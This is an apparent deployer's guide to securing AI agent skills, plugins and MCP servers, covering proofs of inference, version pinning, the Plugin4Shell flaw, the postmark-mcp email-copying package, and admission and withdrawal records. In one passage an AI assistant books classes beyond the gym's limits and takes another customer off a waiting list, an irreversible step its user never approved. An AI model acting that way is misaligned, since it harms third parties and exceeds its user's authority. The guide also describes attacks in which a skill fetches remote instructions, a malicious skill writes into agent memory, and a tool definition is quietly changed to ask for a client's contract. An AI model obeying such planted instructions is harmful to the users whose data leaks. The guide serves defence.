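Xia and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly, because the systems use different hardware and prove somewhat different things. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only the one token that follows the text, though FlashProve can also check a whole stored reply against a looser standard. Sable checks every token and the point where the reply stops. But its proofs are large (about 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens) and would gradually leak the weights of a closed model, so it suits auditors of open models.

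Sable and FlashProve also run their proofs on a slightly different model from the one people normally use. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, and the results can vary slightly between machines. Both systems replace these calculations with whole-number ones so that there is an exact result to prove. On one model, the most likely next token in Sable's version matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Average scores changed less. On two other models, Sable's version stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. The difference could affect an agent more than it affected those scores, because one changed token early in a run might send the agent to a different folder.

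Song avoids the substitute model by checking random samples of the ordinary computation. On a small example this still takes about 103 times as long as running the model, so Song suggests proving perhaps 1% of replies. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation and still pass. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another sampling method, which takes milliseconds on a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM. Its proofs are about 19 times as large as zkLLM's and include some of the model's weights. Sampling of this kind seems better suited to deterring a provider from routinely substituting a cheaper model than to certifying one important test.

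For an open model, proving the expense test is now affordable. Sable took 398 seconds to prove a 16,384-token sequence, which would cost about 28 cents at the same price. If each of 300 runs fit in a sequence of that length, proving them all would take about 33 hours on one GPU and cost about $83.

However, the proof would cover only the text the model produced. It would show the model's requests to open the trip folder and run the totals script, but not what the firm most wants to know: what the script did, where it sent the receipts, and whether Harrow Labs recorded the network traffic honestly. A proof of scoring is limited for the same reason. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes a tool that proves a benchmark score while keeping a closed model's outputs secret, but this shows only that the results were added up correctly. For packages, an enclave is the more promising of the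 two methods because it can hold the whole sandbox.

### What is in use and what is only a proposal

Hardly any signed evaluation results or behavioral attestations have reached the people who install packages. Companies use signatures and hardware certificates every day to identify code and builds, not to certify how the software behaves.

| Type of evidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signed build provenance | In use on npm and elsewhere |
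| Signed verification summaries | Working tools, such as Oracle's Macaron |
| Signed test results in the in-toto format | Published format; none found for skills or plugins |
| Hardware certificates for running code | In use for private inference |
| Hardware certificates for test results | Prototype on three benchmarks |
| Cryptographic proofs of a model's output | Open-source prototypes |
| "Tested" status for skills, credentials for agents | Proposals |
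| Signed behavioral test results on a large marketplace | None found |

ClawHub's published audits come closest to the last of these, but they don't involve running the package. Tessl has a place to show test results. Anthropic and OpenAI test some tools by running them, but neither describes publishing a signed record of what happened. This is a missed opportunity, because the two companies already do some of the work, and deployers would learn much more from a signed list of the test cases, the model and the date than from a label.

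### Weak tests, friendly evaluators and old results

A genuine evaluation result can come from a bad test. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof of an evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", and the same is true of signatures and enclaves. If Harrow Labs' suite never includes a foreign receipt, every method described here will correctly certify that the plugin passed, even if the totals script misreads every decimal comma.

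Publishing the test suite lets deployers judge it, but it also lets a publisher build a package that passes those tests and little else. With an enclave, the test data can stay secret while an outside party, such as a regulator, approves them, but the firm must then trust that party's judgment. Harrow Labs could also publish most of the suite and withhold a few cases. That seems best for skills, since readers can see what kind of test it is and publishers can't prepare for all of it.

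Publishers can also choose which results to show. If a skill fails in 10% of uses, the chance that a suite of 20 runs shows no failures is about 12%. But if Tallybrook orders the suite ten times and publishes the best result, the chance of at least one clean set rises to about 73%, and the signature on that result would still be valid. Requiring evaluators to announce each test in a public log before it starts would make missing results visible. The enclaves of Schnabl and colleagues partly do this, because each publishes a statement when it starts, but that first statement does not identify the model.

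A publisher that dislikes Harrow Labs' standards can also hire a more lenient evaluator. Schnabl and colleagues warn that conflicting incentives can produce audits that do not serve the public. Their hardware does not fix this, since a lenient evaluator can run an easy test suite in an enclave too. The deployer therefore has to choose which evaluators to trust. The firm can keep a short list of evaluators whose signatures it accepts and ignore all others, however many Tallybrook displays. A small firm that does not know whom to list could reasonably start with evaluators that have published failures as well as passes.

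Results also go out of date, sometimes within weeks. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The scheme in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* cancels a result when the skill's files change, but switching to a new model doesn't change those files. Checking the model's name in the settings file is not enough to detect a change, because a provider can alter what runs under that name, for example by compressing the model or changing its hidden instructions. If providers routinely proved which model had answered, a deployer could notice a change of model. Until they do, the deployer has to treat a result as expired when its own model or host differs from the tested one, and set an expiry date on each result to account for changes it can't see.

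An expired result can still be useful. If Harrow Labs found that the totals script sends receipts to an unknown address, that finding holds until the file changes, because a new model won't fix the script. A pass on "Find the receipts" is much less reliable after a model change, because it depended on the old model. Automated tests are also quick to repeat. At SkillSentry's speed, an evaluator could retest a thousand skills in a day and a half whenever a major model came out.

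Finally, people may mistake a signature for approval. *Who Governs the Machine?* says of its own proposal that signed tools may still be wrong for the task and may contain flaws that were present at signing. Harrow Labs can reduce this confusion by listing the tests, permissions and date next to the result instead of showing a green tick. It should also state that it tested the plugin alone, since no single attestation covers what packages can do in combination.

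## Pinning a version and reviewing each update

Suppose the architecture firm has tested version 2.1 of Tallybrook's plugin and installed it on forty computers. Two weeks later, Tallybrook releases version 2.2. If the agents install it automatically, the firm's tests and Harrow Labs' signed result apply to files the firm no longer uses. A pin keeps version 2.1 in place until someone at the firm decides to change it. How well this works depends on what the pin refers to and whether the agent checks it.

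### Version numbers, tags, commits and hashes

A version number is the weakest pin because it is a label the publisher chooses. Some registries, such as npm, don't let a publisher reuse a version number for different contents, so 2.1.0 should stay the same there. In a Git repository, the version in plugin.json is only a line of text, and Tallybrook could rewrite the totals script without changing it. Many configurations also name a range instead of one version. In npm's notation, ^2.1.0 accepts any version from 2.1.0 up to, but not including, 3.0.0, so it accepts 2.2.0 as soon as that version is published.

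A tag is a name that a repository's owner attaches to one commit, usually to mark a release. *Codex CLI Plugin Management from the Terminal* (Vaughan, 2026) shows how to pin a whole Codex marketplace to a tag such as v2.1.0. This is better than following a branch, which moves with every new commit, but the owner can still move the tag to another commit. The tag also pins only the marketplace's own repository, so a plugin stored elsewhere can still change if the marketplace's catalog doesn't name a commit for it.

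Nobody can move a commit identifier in this way, because it is a hash of the files and their history. Most repositories still use SHA-1 for this hash, which researchers broke in 2017 by producing two different files with the same hash. Git has since added a check for that kind of attack, so a full 40-character identifier is still a good pin. But it covers only the repository's contents, and an installation may add other files, such as npm dependencies.

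The strongest pin is a hash of the installed files, since these are what the agent reads and runs. The firm can hash the folder it tested once and compare the result with the hash of the folder on each of the forty computers, however the files got there. The hash must cover file names as well as contents, so that an extra file changes it. It must exclude the plugin's writable data directory, which changes with normal use, so the check does not cover any program stored there.

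A package with dependencies needs a pin for each of them. Package managers keep these pins in a lockfile, which lists the exact version of everything installed, including the dependencies of dependencies, usually with a hash for each. A lockfile works only if the installer uses the versions it lists. With npm, the command "npm ci" installs what the lockfile lists and stops if the lockfile doesn't match the project's stated requirements, whereas "npm install" may change the lockfile to match those requirements.

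Skills rarely have anything this strict, and Nesbitt found that their installation records often lack a hash. OpenClaw does somewhat better for plugins it installs from Git. According to OpenClaw's *CLI commands*, it records the commit it received, but its update command looks up the source again. A deployer can see from the record which version is installed, but the record doesn't keep that version in place.

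The firm can keep a record of its own. For Tallybrook's plugin, it might look like this:

```
package     tallybrook-expenses, version 2.1
source      github.com/tallybrook/expenses, commit 4be1...
files       SHA-256 hash d20a... of the installed folder
approved    November 16, 2026
```

### What an agent must do for a pin to hold

Writing down a commit or hash does nothing by itself. The program that installs the package, which for plugins is usually the agent's host, has to follow through:

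1. It takes the pinned value from a record that the publisher can't edit. If the value is in a marketplace's catalog, whoever runs the marketplace can change it, so a cautious deployer keeps a separate copy.
2. It accepts only exact values. If the user enters a tag or a range, the program looks up the commit or version this refers to now and records that instead.
3. It fetches the pinned version and stops if that version is missing. Falling back to the newest one would drop the pin just when something may have gone wrong.
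4. Before the agent can read or run any of the files, it works out which commit they really came from, or recomputes their hash, and compares the result with the pinned value.
5. It installs the package only if the two match.
6. It leaves the pin alone during automatic updates and repeats the comparison when the agent starts, since another program may have altered the folder.

Many installations have no pin to enforce. A Claude Code marketplace can pin a plugin to a commit in its catalog, but without that pin, a user who reinstalls the plugin gets whatever is on the default branch at that moment. One malicious commit then reaches everybody who installs afterwards. In its August guide to Claude Code plugins, Red Hat warns that updates involve no version pinning and no content hash, which is accurate only for plugins whose catalog entries have no pin. GitHub's Copilot CLI gained the option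 to pin a plugin to an exact commit only in the summer of 2026, with release *github/copilot-cli v1.0.70-0*.

### Plugin4Shell

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that four popular coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) supported commit pins but left out the comparison in step 4. Each requested the pinned commit but never confirmed that it had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make the agents install other files while the pin still appeared to be in effect. AIR, a company that sells security products for agents, found the flaw in May 2026, told the vendors in June and published it on September 17.

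Even if a marketplace reviewed a plugin and pinned it to the reviewed commit, the agent could still install something different, without any carelessness by the victim. Until then, vendors had presented pinning as protection against this. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) notes that GitHub's reference describes a pinned installation as immune to later changes in the repository's branches.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), a report for The Next Web, describes the fix as one line that checks what is actually in the folder and aborts unless it matches the pin.

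| Agent | Fixed version | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 (June 16) | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR; the release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI's public list of changes includes the check; AIR verified it on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Constantin found no fix on September 21, and Digital Matters found none in a check on September 27 |
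| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring it for most users and told AIR on August 4 that it would not patch it |

It is unclear whether Copilot now checks pinned commits. Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects GitHub's notes, mentions no such check in those from the last week of November. GitHub could have added one in an earlier release, or without announcing it, as Anthropic did. Until GitHub confirms a fix, a deployer should assume that a commit pin in Copilot does not hold. Anyone still using Gemini CLI should assume the same permanently.

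Digital Matters also found no CVE number for the flaw. Many companies' security tools use these public identifiers to look for vulnerable software, so the architecture firm can't count on such a tool to warn it about an old copy of Claude Code and has to check the version itself.

OpenAI's published change adds the missing comparison, which supports AIR's report that the flaw existed, but the claims about its scale come only from AIR. AIR announced "millions of agents affected", which can only mean agents that had the flaw, since an attack also required control of a plugin's repository. As evidence that such control is not hard to get, AIR reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. Those figures also come only from AIR, which says in the same announcement that customers of its marketplace and filter were not exposed to Plugin4Shell.

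AIR's argument that no marketplace could have fully solved the problem is convincing, because the agent resolves the pin on the user's computer after the marketplace has done its work. A marketplace could have reduced the risk by accepting plugins from fewer code-hosting services, but this would have excluded services that the agents officially support and would not have helped Gemini CLI users.

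A deployer can also do the comparison without relying on the agent. If the firm hashes the installed folder before anyone uses the plugin, and the hash matches the one it recorded for version 2.1, the files are the ones it tested.

### Instructions that arrive after the check

Pinning a skill, even perfectly, does not cover instructions that the skill fetches from the web. AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a skill it built and published in a popular marketplace. The skill contained no malicious code but sent agents to an outside address whose contents AIR could change later. Every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, rated the skill safe, as Constantin (2026) reported in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram and says it reached roughly 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts.

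That number comes only from AIR. The company designed the demonstration to be harmless and collected only users' email addresses, yet its September announcement describes the same episode as having "seized control" of more than 26,000 agents. Collecting an address shows that an agent followed an outside instruction, which is worrying, but it doesn't show what else each agent would have done or what its host would have allowed.

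The scanners may have been right about the files they read, but they checked only the skill as it was on the day of the scan, and the part that mattered was outside the skill. Pinning the version would have failed for the same reason.

The simplest remedy is to put the outside text into the package. If Tallybrook's skill told the agent to read current hotel limits from a web page, the firm could ask Tallybrook to ship them in the limits file instead, where the hash would cover them. The limits would sometimes be out of date, but any change would arrive as an update that somebody could read. Anthropic's rule against packages that fetch instructions about Claude's behavior has the same purpose. If a skill needs live information, such as exchange rates, the firm can allow that one address and treat what comes back as data, so that the agent doesn't follow any instructions in it, such as one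 to open a mailbox.

A pin also doesn't cover software that a script downloads when it runs, so the deployer has to search the package for downloads as well as web pages, and pin or block each one.

### Changes to a remote tool

With a remote server, the deployer has no files to pin, but the host can save the tool definitions it receives and detect when they change. These changes matter because the model reads the definitions. A server could pass its first review with a plain description of submit_report and later add an instruction to attach the client's contract.

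ETDI, or Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, is a 2025 proposal by Bhatt, Narajala and Habler that builds this into MCP. Applied to the expense server, it would work as follows:

1. Tallybrook gives the definition of submit_report a version number, lists the permissions that the tool needs, and signs the whole.
2. The firm's host checks the signature with Tallybrook's public key before it shows the tool to anyone.
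3. Somebody at the firm approves the tool, and the host saves the approved version of the definition.
4. In later sessions, the host compares the definition it receives with the saved one. If Tallybrook has issued a new version or wants more permissions, the host asks for approval again.
5. If the contents have changed but the signature no longer matches, the host refuses the tool.

A fuller version of the proposal uses OAuth, a common standard for granting one service limited access to another, so that an identity provider confirms the publisher and the permissions. It can also check each call against a set of rules. For example, the firm might allow submit_report to run only during a user's expense session.

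The firm can get some of the same protection without the publisher's help by recording a hash of each definition. A line for submit_report in its own record would let it detect a change. The signature also provides evidence that the change came from Tallybrook and not from an intruder who controls the server but not the signing key.

Bhatt and colleagues describe a design but report no user trial, so their paper doesn't show how often people would refuse a harmful change. I would not expect people to refuse harmful changes often if every change produced the same warning.

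The hash changes whether an update fixes a spelling mistake or adds a request for contracts. The host should therefore show the old and new text side by side, and could skip the approval prompt for changes that only remove permissions.

ETDI also has the main gap in OpenAI's daily comparison of tool definitions, which is that the program behind a definition can change while the definition stays the same. If a deployer can't accept that, the remaining choices are to run a pinned copy of the server on its own machines, if the publisher offers one, or to limit what the server receives.

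### Fifteen clean releases of postmark-mcp

Pinning also postpones the decision whether to approve an update, because the firm will eventually want version 2.2. The postmark-mcp case shows why a good record of earlier releases is not enough to approve the next one.

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. In September 2025, somebody unconnected with Postmark published an npm package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the service. The package was copied from Postmark's own public code. Its first fifteen versions did what they appeared to do. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17, also sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Koi, the company that later audited ClawHub, reported this about a week after the release. The publisher then deleted the package from npm, but that did not remove it from computers where it was already installed.

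Koi estimated that about 300 organizations were affected. It assumed that about a fifth of some 1,500 weekly downloads led to real use. The Hacker News reported 1,643 total downloads of the package, and some downloads of almost any npm package come from automated copying. The package certainly contained the harmful line, because anyone with a copy could read it. Postmark confirmed that the package was not its own.

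A deployer who had pinned version 1.0.15 would have kept a harmless copy. One whose configuration named no version could have received the harmful 1.0.16 just by setting up a new computer. The fifteen clean versions were also weaker evidence of trustworthiness than their number suggests, because the publisher had released them all in the two days before the harmful one.

Reviewing the update would have been easy. The harmful change was a single line containing an email address that had no reason to be there. A person who compared the two versions would have been far more likely to notice it than one who read all of version 1.0.16. The main practical advantage of pinning is that the deployer has an approved version to compare with, so the work of each review depends on how much has changed rather than on the size of the package.

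For an ordinary package, the reviewer should look for new web addresses, new dependencies, new commands and wider permissions. The reviewer should compare the update with the last version the firm approved, even if the firm has skipped releases since then. Otherwise, when the firm moves from 2.1 to 2.3, the reviewer could miss a change introduced in 2.2.

Instructions need a slower reading than code, because a small edit can have a large effect. Suppose Tallybrook changes "Find the receipts for the trip" to "Find the receipts and any correspondence about the trip." The new wording adds no address, command or dependency, so a scanner might well pass it, but it causes the agent to search the mailbox. The firm should rerun its sandbox tests after any edit to SKILL.md. If only the limits file has changed, checking the new limits may be enough.

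### Updating at once or waiting

A firm that reviews every update still has to decide when to install it. Waiting gives scanners, researchers and other users time to find a bad release, but it also leaves known security flaws unpatched for longer.

The benefit of waiting to install an update depends on how quickly others find the problem. *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025), by the security engineer William Woodruff, examines ten attacks on software packages. Eight of them could reach victims for less than a week, and seven of those for about half a day or less. Waiting fourteen days would have avoided nine of the ten. Woodruff chose the cases by hand, and undiscovered attacks can't appear in such a list, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

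Cases involving agent packages are less encouraging:

| Case | Time before discovery or removal | Would one day have helped? | Would seven days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChainDrop worm on npm | Removal began after about an hour | Yes, in most cases | Yes |
| Paperclip campaign, PyPI packages | Under two hours | Yes | Yes |
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | About a week | No | Borderline |
| Paperclip campaign, altered skills | About three weeks | No | No |

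Waiting a day before installing a new release works well on PyPI and npm, where several companies examine new uploads within hours, but it does very little for skills if nobody examines them for three weeks.

A rough calculation shows how the two risks trade off. Suppose that 5 in 10,000 updates are malicious, and that others find them as quickly as they found Woodruff's ten attacks. Suppose also that one update in six fixes a security flaw, and that each day of delay carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody exploits that flaw at the firm. (These rates are invented, apart from the speed of discovery.) For 10,000 updates, the expected numbers are:

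| Wait | Malicious updates installed | Old flaws exploited during the wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 1 day | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 7 days | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 14 days | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

On these assumptions, one day is the best of the four choices, because most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first hours, while the risk from unpatched flaws keeps growing. Different assumptions can easily change this answer. If attackers are already using a flaw, the chance of exploitation might be a hundred times higher, and even one day is too long. If malicious skills take three weeks to come to light, all three waits delay updates without avoiding the malicious ones.

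Security fixes can be treated separately from other updates. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, lets a project delay ordinary updates for a set period without delaying security updates. It identifies security updates from a database of known vulnerabilities, which is safer than trusting the publisher's description, since an attacker can also call a release an urgent fix. Few skills have entries in such a database, so for most of them someone at the firm has to read the change and judge whether it fixes something important.

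Waiting a week before installing an update can help even if every deployer does it, because users are not the only people who find problems. Security companies scan new npm releases as they appear, which is how ChainDrop was discovered. Fewer people examine new releases of skills, so a problem is more likely to go unnoticed while everyone waits, and a deployer should spend the waiting period on its own review.

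Package managers have begun to delay installing new releases by default. The npm-compatible manager pnpm added an optional minimum release age in September 2025 and made one day the default in version 11. npm added a similar setting in early 2026 but left it off unless the user chose a period. These settings can protect an MCP server that a host installs through one of these package managers, but not a skill copied from a repository.

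Agents' default update settings vary. According to Anthropic's documentation in early 2026, Claude Code updated plugins from Anthropic's own marketplaces automatically by default, but not plugins from other marketplaces. This is reasonable if Anthropic checks new versions well, but a deployer who wants to review each update has to turn off automatic updates for Anthropic's marketplaces.

For skills and plugins from Git, the firm will usually have to enforce the waiting period itself. It should count from the day it first saw the new commit, because authors can backdate Git commits.

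## Deciding on admission, permissions and withdrawal

The architecture firm now has a pinned copy of version 2.1 of Tallybrook's plugin, along with scan findings and test results for those files. Somebody still has to decide whether the agents may use the plugin and what they may access while using it. Organizations often record such decisions in an allowlist, which names the only packages employees may install. A list of names isn't enough, because a year later nobody will remember why a package is on it.

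### What the official guidance recommends

The broadest guide is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) covers MCP servers. *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), still at version 0.5, covers skills. It comes from OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software security risks.

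All three recommend an inventory. The five countries' agencies want an approved list of tools and versions that the deployer regularly rechecks. OWASP recommends recording each skill's name, version, hash, installation date, installer and latest scan, and requiring approval for every installation and update. The NSA adds patch history and known security concerns. It also advises organizations to scan their own networks for unapproved MCP servers, which helps show whether the inventory is complete.

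The two guides differ on sensitive data. The five countries' agencies say that organizations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The NSA helped write that advice, but in its own guide from the same month it accepts tools that handle health or financial records if the organization separates and controls them. For private data, it prefers a server that the organization runs itself. Tallybrook's plugin could therefore handle receipts with clients' names on them under the NSA's guide, but not under the stricter joint advice. Even then, the NSA would prefer that the submit_report server not run on Tallybrook's computers.

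Deployers cannot yet follow some of OWASP's advice in practice. OWASP tells them to reject unsigned skills, but the Agent Skills format defines no signature, so a firm that applied this rule strictly could install very few skills. A firm can get part of the benefit of signing by recording its own hash of each skill, which lets it detect later changes.

The US standards institute, NIST, has not finished its controls for agents. In *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, NIST plans one set of controls for single agents and another for groups of agents, but in October the only draft available there was an outline for predictive AI. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI, under a September executive order.) On November 9, NIST (2026) also released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until December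 18. The classification will give people a common vocabulary, but a deployer can't use it as a checklist for admission.

### Permissions limit what a failure costs

Testing puts a bound on how often a package fails, while permissions put a bound on how much each failure costs. The expected yearly loss is the product of three numbers:

loss = uses per year × failure rate × cost per failure

The firm files 480 reports a year, and after 300 clean test runs a failure rate of up to 1% is still plausible. Suppose a failure costs €20,000 if the agent can read a whole mailbox and €200 if it can read only one trip's receipts (both figures are invented). At the 1% rate, the expected loss is €96,000 a year with mailbox access and €960 without it. Removing that access takes a few minutes, while achieving the same hundredfold reduction by testing would require lowering the bound to 0.01%, which takes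 about 30,000 clean runs.

The agent should also have its own account in the expense system, one that can submit reports but can't change bank details or read other people's claims. The NSA illustrates the risk of broader access with the MCP server for GitHub. Users gave its tools access to all their repositories at once, so a compromised tool could copy private material into a public repository. The five countries' agencies describe an invented case in which a purchasing agent has broad access to finances, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool can approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made the requests.

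Network limits work even against behavior that every scan and test missed. The NSA recommends filtering outgoing traffic so that it can reach only specific addresses. If the totals script tried to send receipts anywhere else, the filter would block it. The filter can't control what Tallybrook does with receipts that arrive at the permitted address, so the firm also has to limit what it sends there.

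Human approval is most useful for actions that are hard to reverse. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list, which it could not undo. The user wanted a booking but had not approved either step. The five countries' agencies say that the people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, and that the agent should not be able to change its own permissions.

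Approval has limits too. An employee who reads the draft report can notice a wrong total, but not that a script has already sent the receipts somewhere. People also stop reading approval requests when they get too many. The expense skill would produce about two requests a working day across the firm, few enough to read properly.

All of this works only if something outside the package enforces the limits. In a host such as Claude Code, a plugin inherits all the user's permissions, so the firm can run the agent under a separate account on the computer or in a sandbox.

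### An admission record for the expense plugin

The record below fits on one page. The entries are invented, but each corresponds to a check that the firm can make.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Package | tallybrook-expenses, version 2.1 |
| Publisher | Tallybrook; the firm took the listing's address from its contract |
| Hash | d20a... for the installed folder; commit 4be1... |
| Marketplace checks | Plugin: passed the directory's scan or a reviewer cleared it. Server: automatic scan only |
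| Scan results | One warning, that the totals script reads an access key. The accountant checked: it is the plugin's own key, and the script sends it only to the expense system |
| Test results | 300 sandbox runs with the firm's own model and host; no receipts went to unlisted addresses. The agent opened a private letter, with and without the skill |
| Not verified | What Tallybrook's server does with receipts after they arrive |
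| Permissions granted | Read the trip folder and the limits file; run the totals script; contact the expense server. No mailbox |
| Human approval | An employee approves every submit_report call, and the host enforces this |
| Data allowed | Receipts without clients' names |
| Credentials | One account in the expense system, for the agent only |
| Approved by | The office manager, November 16, 2026 |
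| Next review | December 15, 2026, because the hotel limits expire on December 31. Earlier if the version, model, host or tool definitions change |

The "not verified" line keeps later readers from assuming that somebody checked everything. It also explains that the firm keeps clients' names out of the receipts because the firm can't see what happens on the server. The firm denied the agent access to the mailbox because the agent had opened the private letter.

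If the tests had shown the script sending receipts to an unknown address, the record would end in a refusal. The firm should keep records of refusals too, so that nobody later approves the same version without knowing about the finding.

The firm may also want to attach a list of what the installation changed, which will be very useful if the firm later removes the software. OWASP's *Skill Development Best Practices* recommends that installers produce such a receipt, covering settings files, instruction files and server connections, and that deployers store it with the approval record.

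A company on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can do some of this in the product. Administrators can see the scan result for each uploaded package in an inventory. If a scan blocks a package, someone with the right permission can select "Allow anyway". This override applies only to that version, and they can revoke it later. According to Anthropic, it also removes the warning banner for everyone with access to the package. The company therefore has to record the reason for the override itself, because other employees won't see that there was a warning.

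### Which missing evidence should stop a package

How much evidence is enough depends on the use. An enthusiast's twenty-line skill that tells an agent how to sort receipts into folders needs little evidence if it has no scripts, the agent works on copies, and the host has no network access. Tallybrook's plugin needs much more if the firm lets it search the partners' mailboxes for receipts and submit reports without approval.

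| If this is missing | Sorting skill | Unattended expense plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed identity of the publisher | Admit | Stop |
| Hash of the exact files | Stop until the firm records one | Stop |
| A careful reading by a person | Stop | Stop |
| Scanner results | Admit if a person has read it | Stop |
| Sandbox tests with the firm's model and host | Admit after a few trial runs | Stop |
| Confirmation that the host enforces the limits | Stop | Stop |
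| Publisher's written terms for the data it receives | Not needed | Stop |
| A way to undo mistakes | Not needed, since the agent works on copies | Stop |

The sorting skill is safe to admit mainly because the host restricts what it can do. If nobody has confirmed that network access is off, the skill can't be treated as low-risk, and the enthusiast's identity matters.

Even with complete evidence, running the plugin unattended would not be a good idea, because Tallybrook's server remains unverified and the partners' mailboxes contain far more than the task needs. The firm can get most of the benefit by having employees put receipts in a folder and approve each report, as the admission record describes. It can also widen access in stages, as the five countries' agencies recommend. For example, three employees might use the plugin only for drafts in the first month, and the firm could then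 allow submission if the logs match the tests.

OWASP proposes a skill format that includes a risk tier, from L0 for safe to L3 for destructive. The tier would help sort a long list of skills, but the publisher can't know which mailboxes a deployer will connect, so the deployer has to assign its own tier to each use.

### When a marketplace removes a package

A deployer who pins versions can easily miss a removal. The installed copy keeps working, and a firm that has turned off automatic updates won't notice that they have stopped. Marketplaces and registries also differ in what happens to copies that people have already installed:

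| Source | The listing | Installed copies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's directory, when a publisher delists a plugin | Disappears, though this can take time to reach every app | Get no more updates and "may be removed" |
| Official MCP Registry | Stays readable with the status "deleted" | The status change alone does nothing to them |
| skills.sh, after the Paperclip campaign | Vercel removed it | Users had to delete them by hand |
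| npm, after the postmark-mcp case | The publisher deleted it | Stayed on users' computers |

The first two rows describe written rules, and the other two each describe what happened in one case. The word "may" in Anthropic's rule means a deployer could lose a working tool or keep a harmful one. In its submission instructions, Anthropic applies the rule when a publisher delists a plugin, but does not say whether it deletes copies of plugins that it removes itself. The firm should assume that removal from a registry will not delete the copies on its computers.

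It therefore has to look for removals. Someone can check every listing on the allowlist once a week, by hand or with a short script, and subscribe to the publishers' and registries' security notices. OWASP also recommends rescanning installed skills as scanners improve. A missing listing is a good reason to suspend a package until someone finds out why it is missing, but it doesn't prove that the package is harmful. The publisher may only have changed its name or gone out of business.

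Red Hat advises plugin maintainers to publish a private contact for reporting vulnerabilities and an incident plan that covers withdrawing bad versions and notifying users. A deployer can check for both before admitting a package.

### Withdrawing a harmful package

If Tallybrook's plugin turned out to be harmful, the firm could proceed as follows:

1. Block the plugin on the allowlist and cut off its network access on all forty computers.
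2. Save a copy of the installed folder, the plugin's data directory and the logs.
3. Delete the plugin, disconnect its server, and check the agent's memory and settings for anything it left behind.
4. Replace every credential that the plugin could have reached.
5. Work out whose data it handled, and tell those people and the marketplace.
6. Find out which check should have caught the problem, and change the approval process.

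OWASP's incident checklist covers isolating the agents, revoking credentials, looking for further damage, notifying the registry and reviewing approvals, but it leaves out saving evidence and telling affected people. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), a set of voluntary practices from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, includes both. It is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to deployers. Its definition of an incident excludes actions that an "adversarial source" directed the agent to take, so it would not cover an agent that obeyed a malicious skill. The advice on evidence and notification is still sensible in that case.

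The third step matters because a harmful skill can write instructions into the agent's long-term memory, where they remain after somebody uninstalls the skill. The list of changes from the installation shows where to look first.

The firm should replace every credential the plugin could have reached, whether or not anyone saw the plugin use it. Under the permissions in the admission record, that means the agent's expense account and the plugin's access key. If the plugin had run with an employee's full rights, the list would include email, cloud storage, saved browser passwords and any access keys on the computer, for all forty employees. The firm should remove the plugin before issuing new credentials, or the plugin may collect those too. It should also cancel old access tokens in the expense system itself. The NSA points out that MCP sets no rules for revoking tokens, so disconnecting a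 server in the host may leave its token valid.

To do any of this, the firm needs to know which computers had which version and when, what the agent sent and to whom, and which accounts it used. Without those records, it would have to treat every report since November as affected.

### Legal duties

Unlike the voluntary guidance above, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is binding. It covers software and hardware products on the EU market, including any remote processing that is part of them. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers, defined as those who develop a product, or have it developed, and market it under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. If Tallybrook markets its plugin in the EU, it is probably a manufacturer, and its submit_report server probably counts as part of the product. The architecture firm does not become a manufacturer by installing the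 plugin, but it would if it built the plugin into an expense agent and sold that agent to other architects under its own name.

The firm would then have to follow the due-diligence rule in Article 13, which requires manufacturers to "exercise due diligence when integrating components sourced from third parties" so that the components do not compromise the product's security (European Union, 2024). The act's preamble gives examples, such as checking a component's history of security updates, looking for known vulnerabilities and running additional security tests. An admission record would be a good way to show that the firm had done this. Manufacturers don't have to follow the rule yet. The act entered into force in December 2024, but most of its obligations apply only from December 11, 2027 (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

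The reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security, must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users, which gives deployers another way to learn of a problem. *CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that the reporting duties cover products already on the market, including those the manufacturer no longer supports.

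Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, the duty to report falls on manufacturers and, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on open-source software stewards. Stewards are organizations that support open-source projects over the long term. A company that only uses a plugin does not have to report under this act. NCSC Ireland's government web page, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, states that "all entities" must now report, which is broader than the act.

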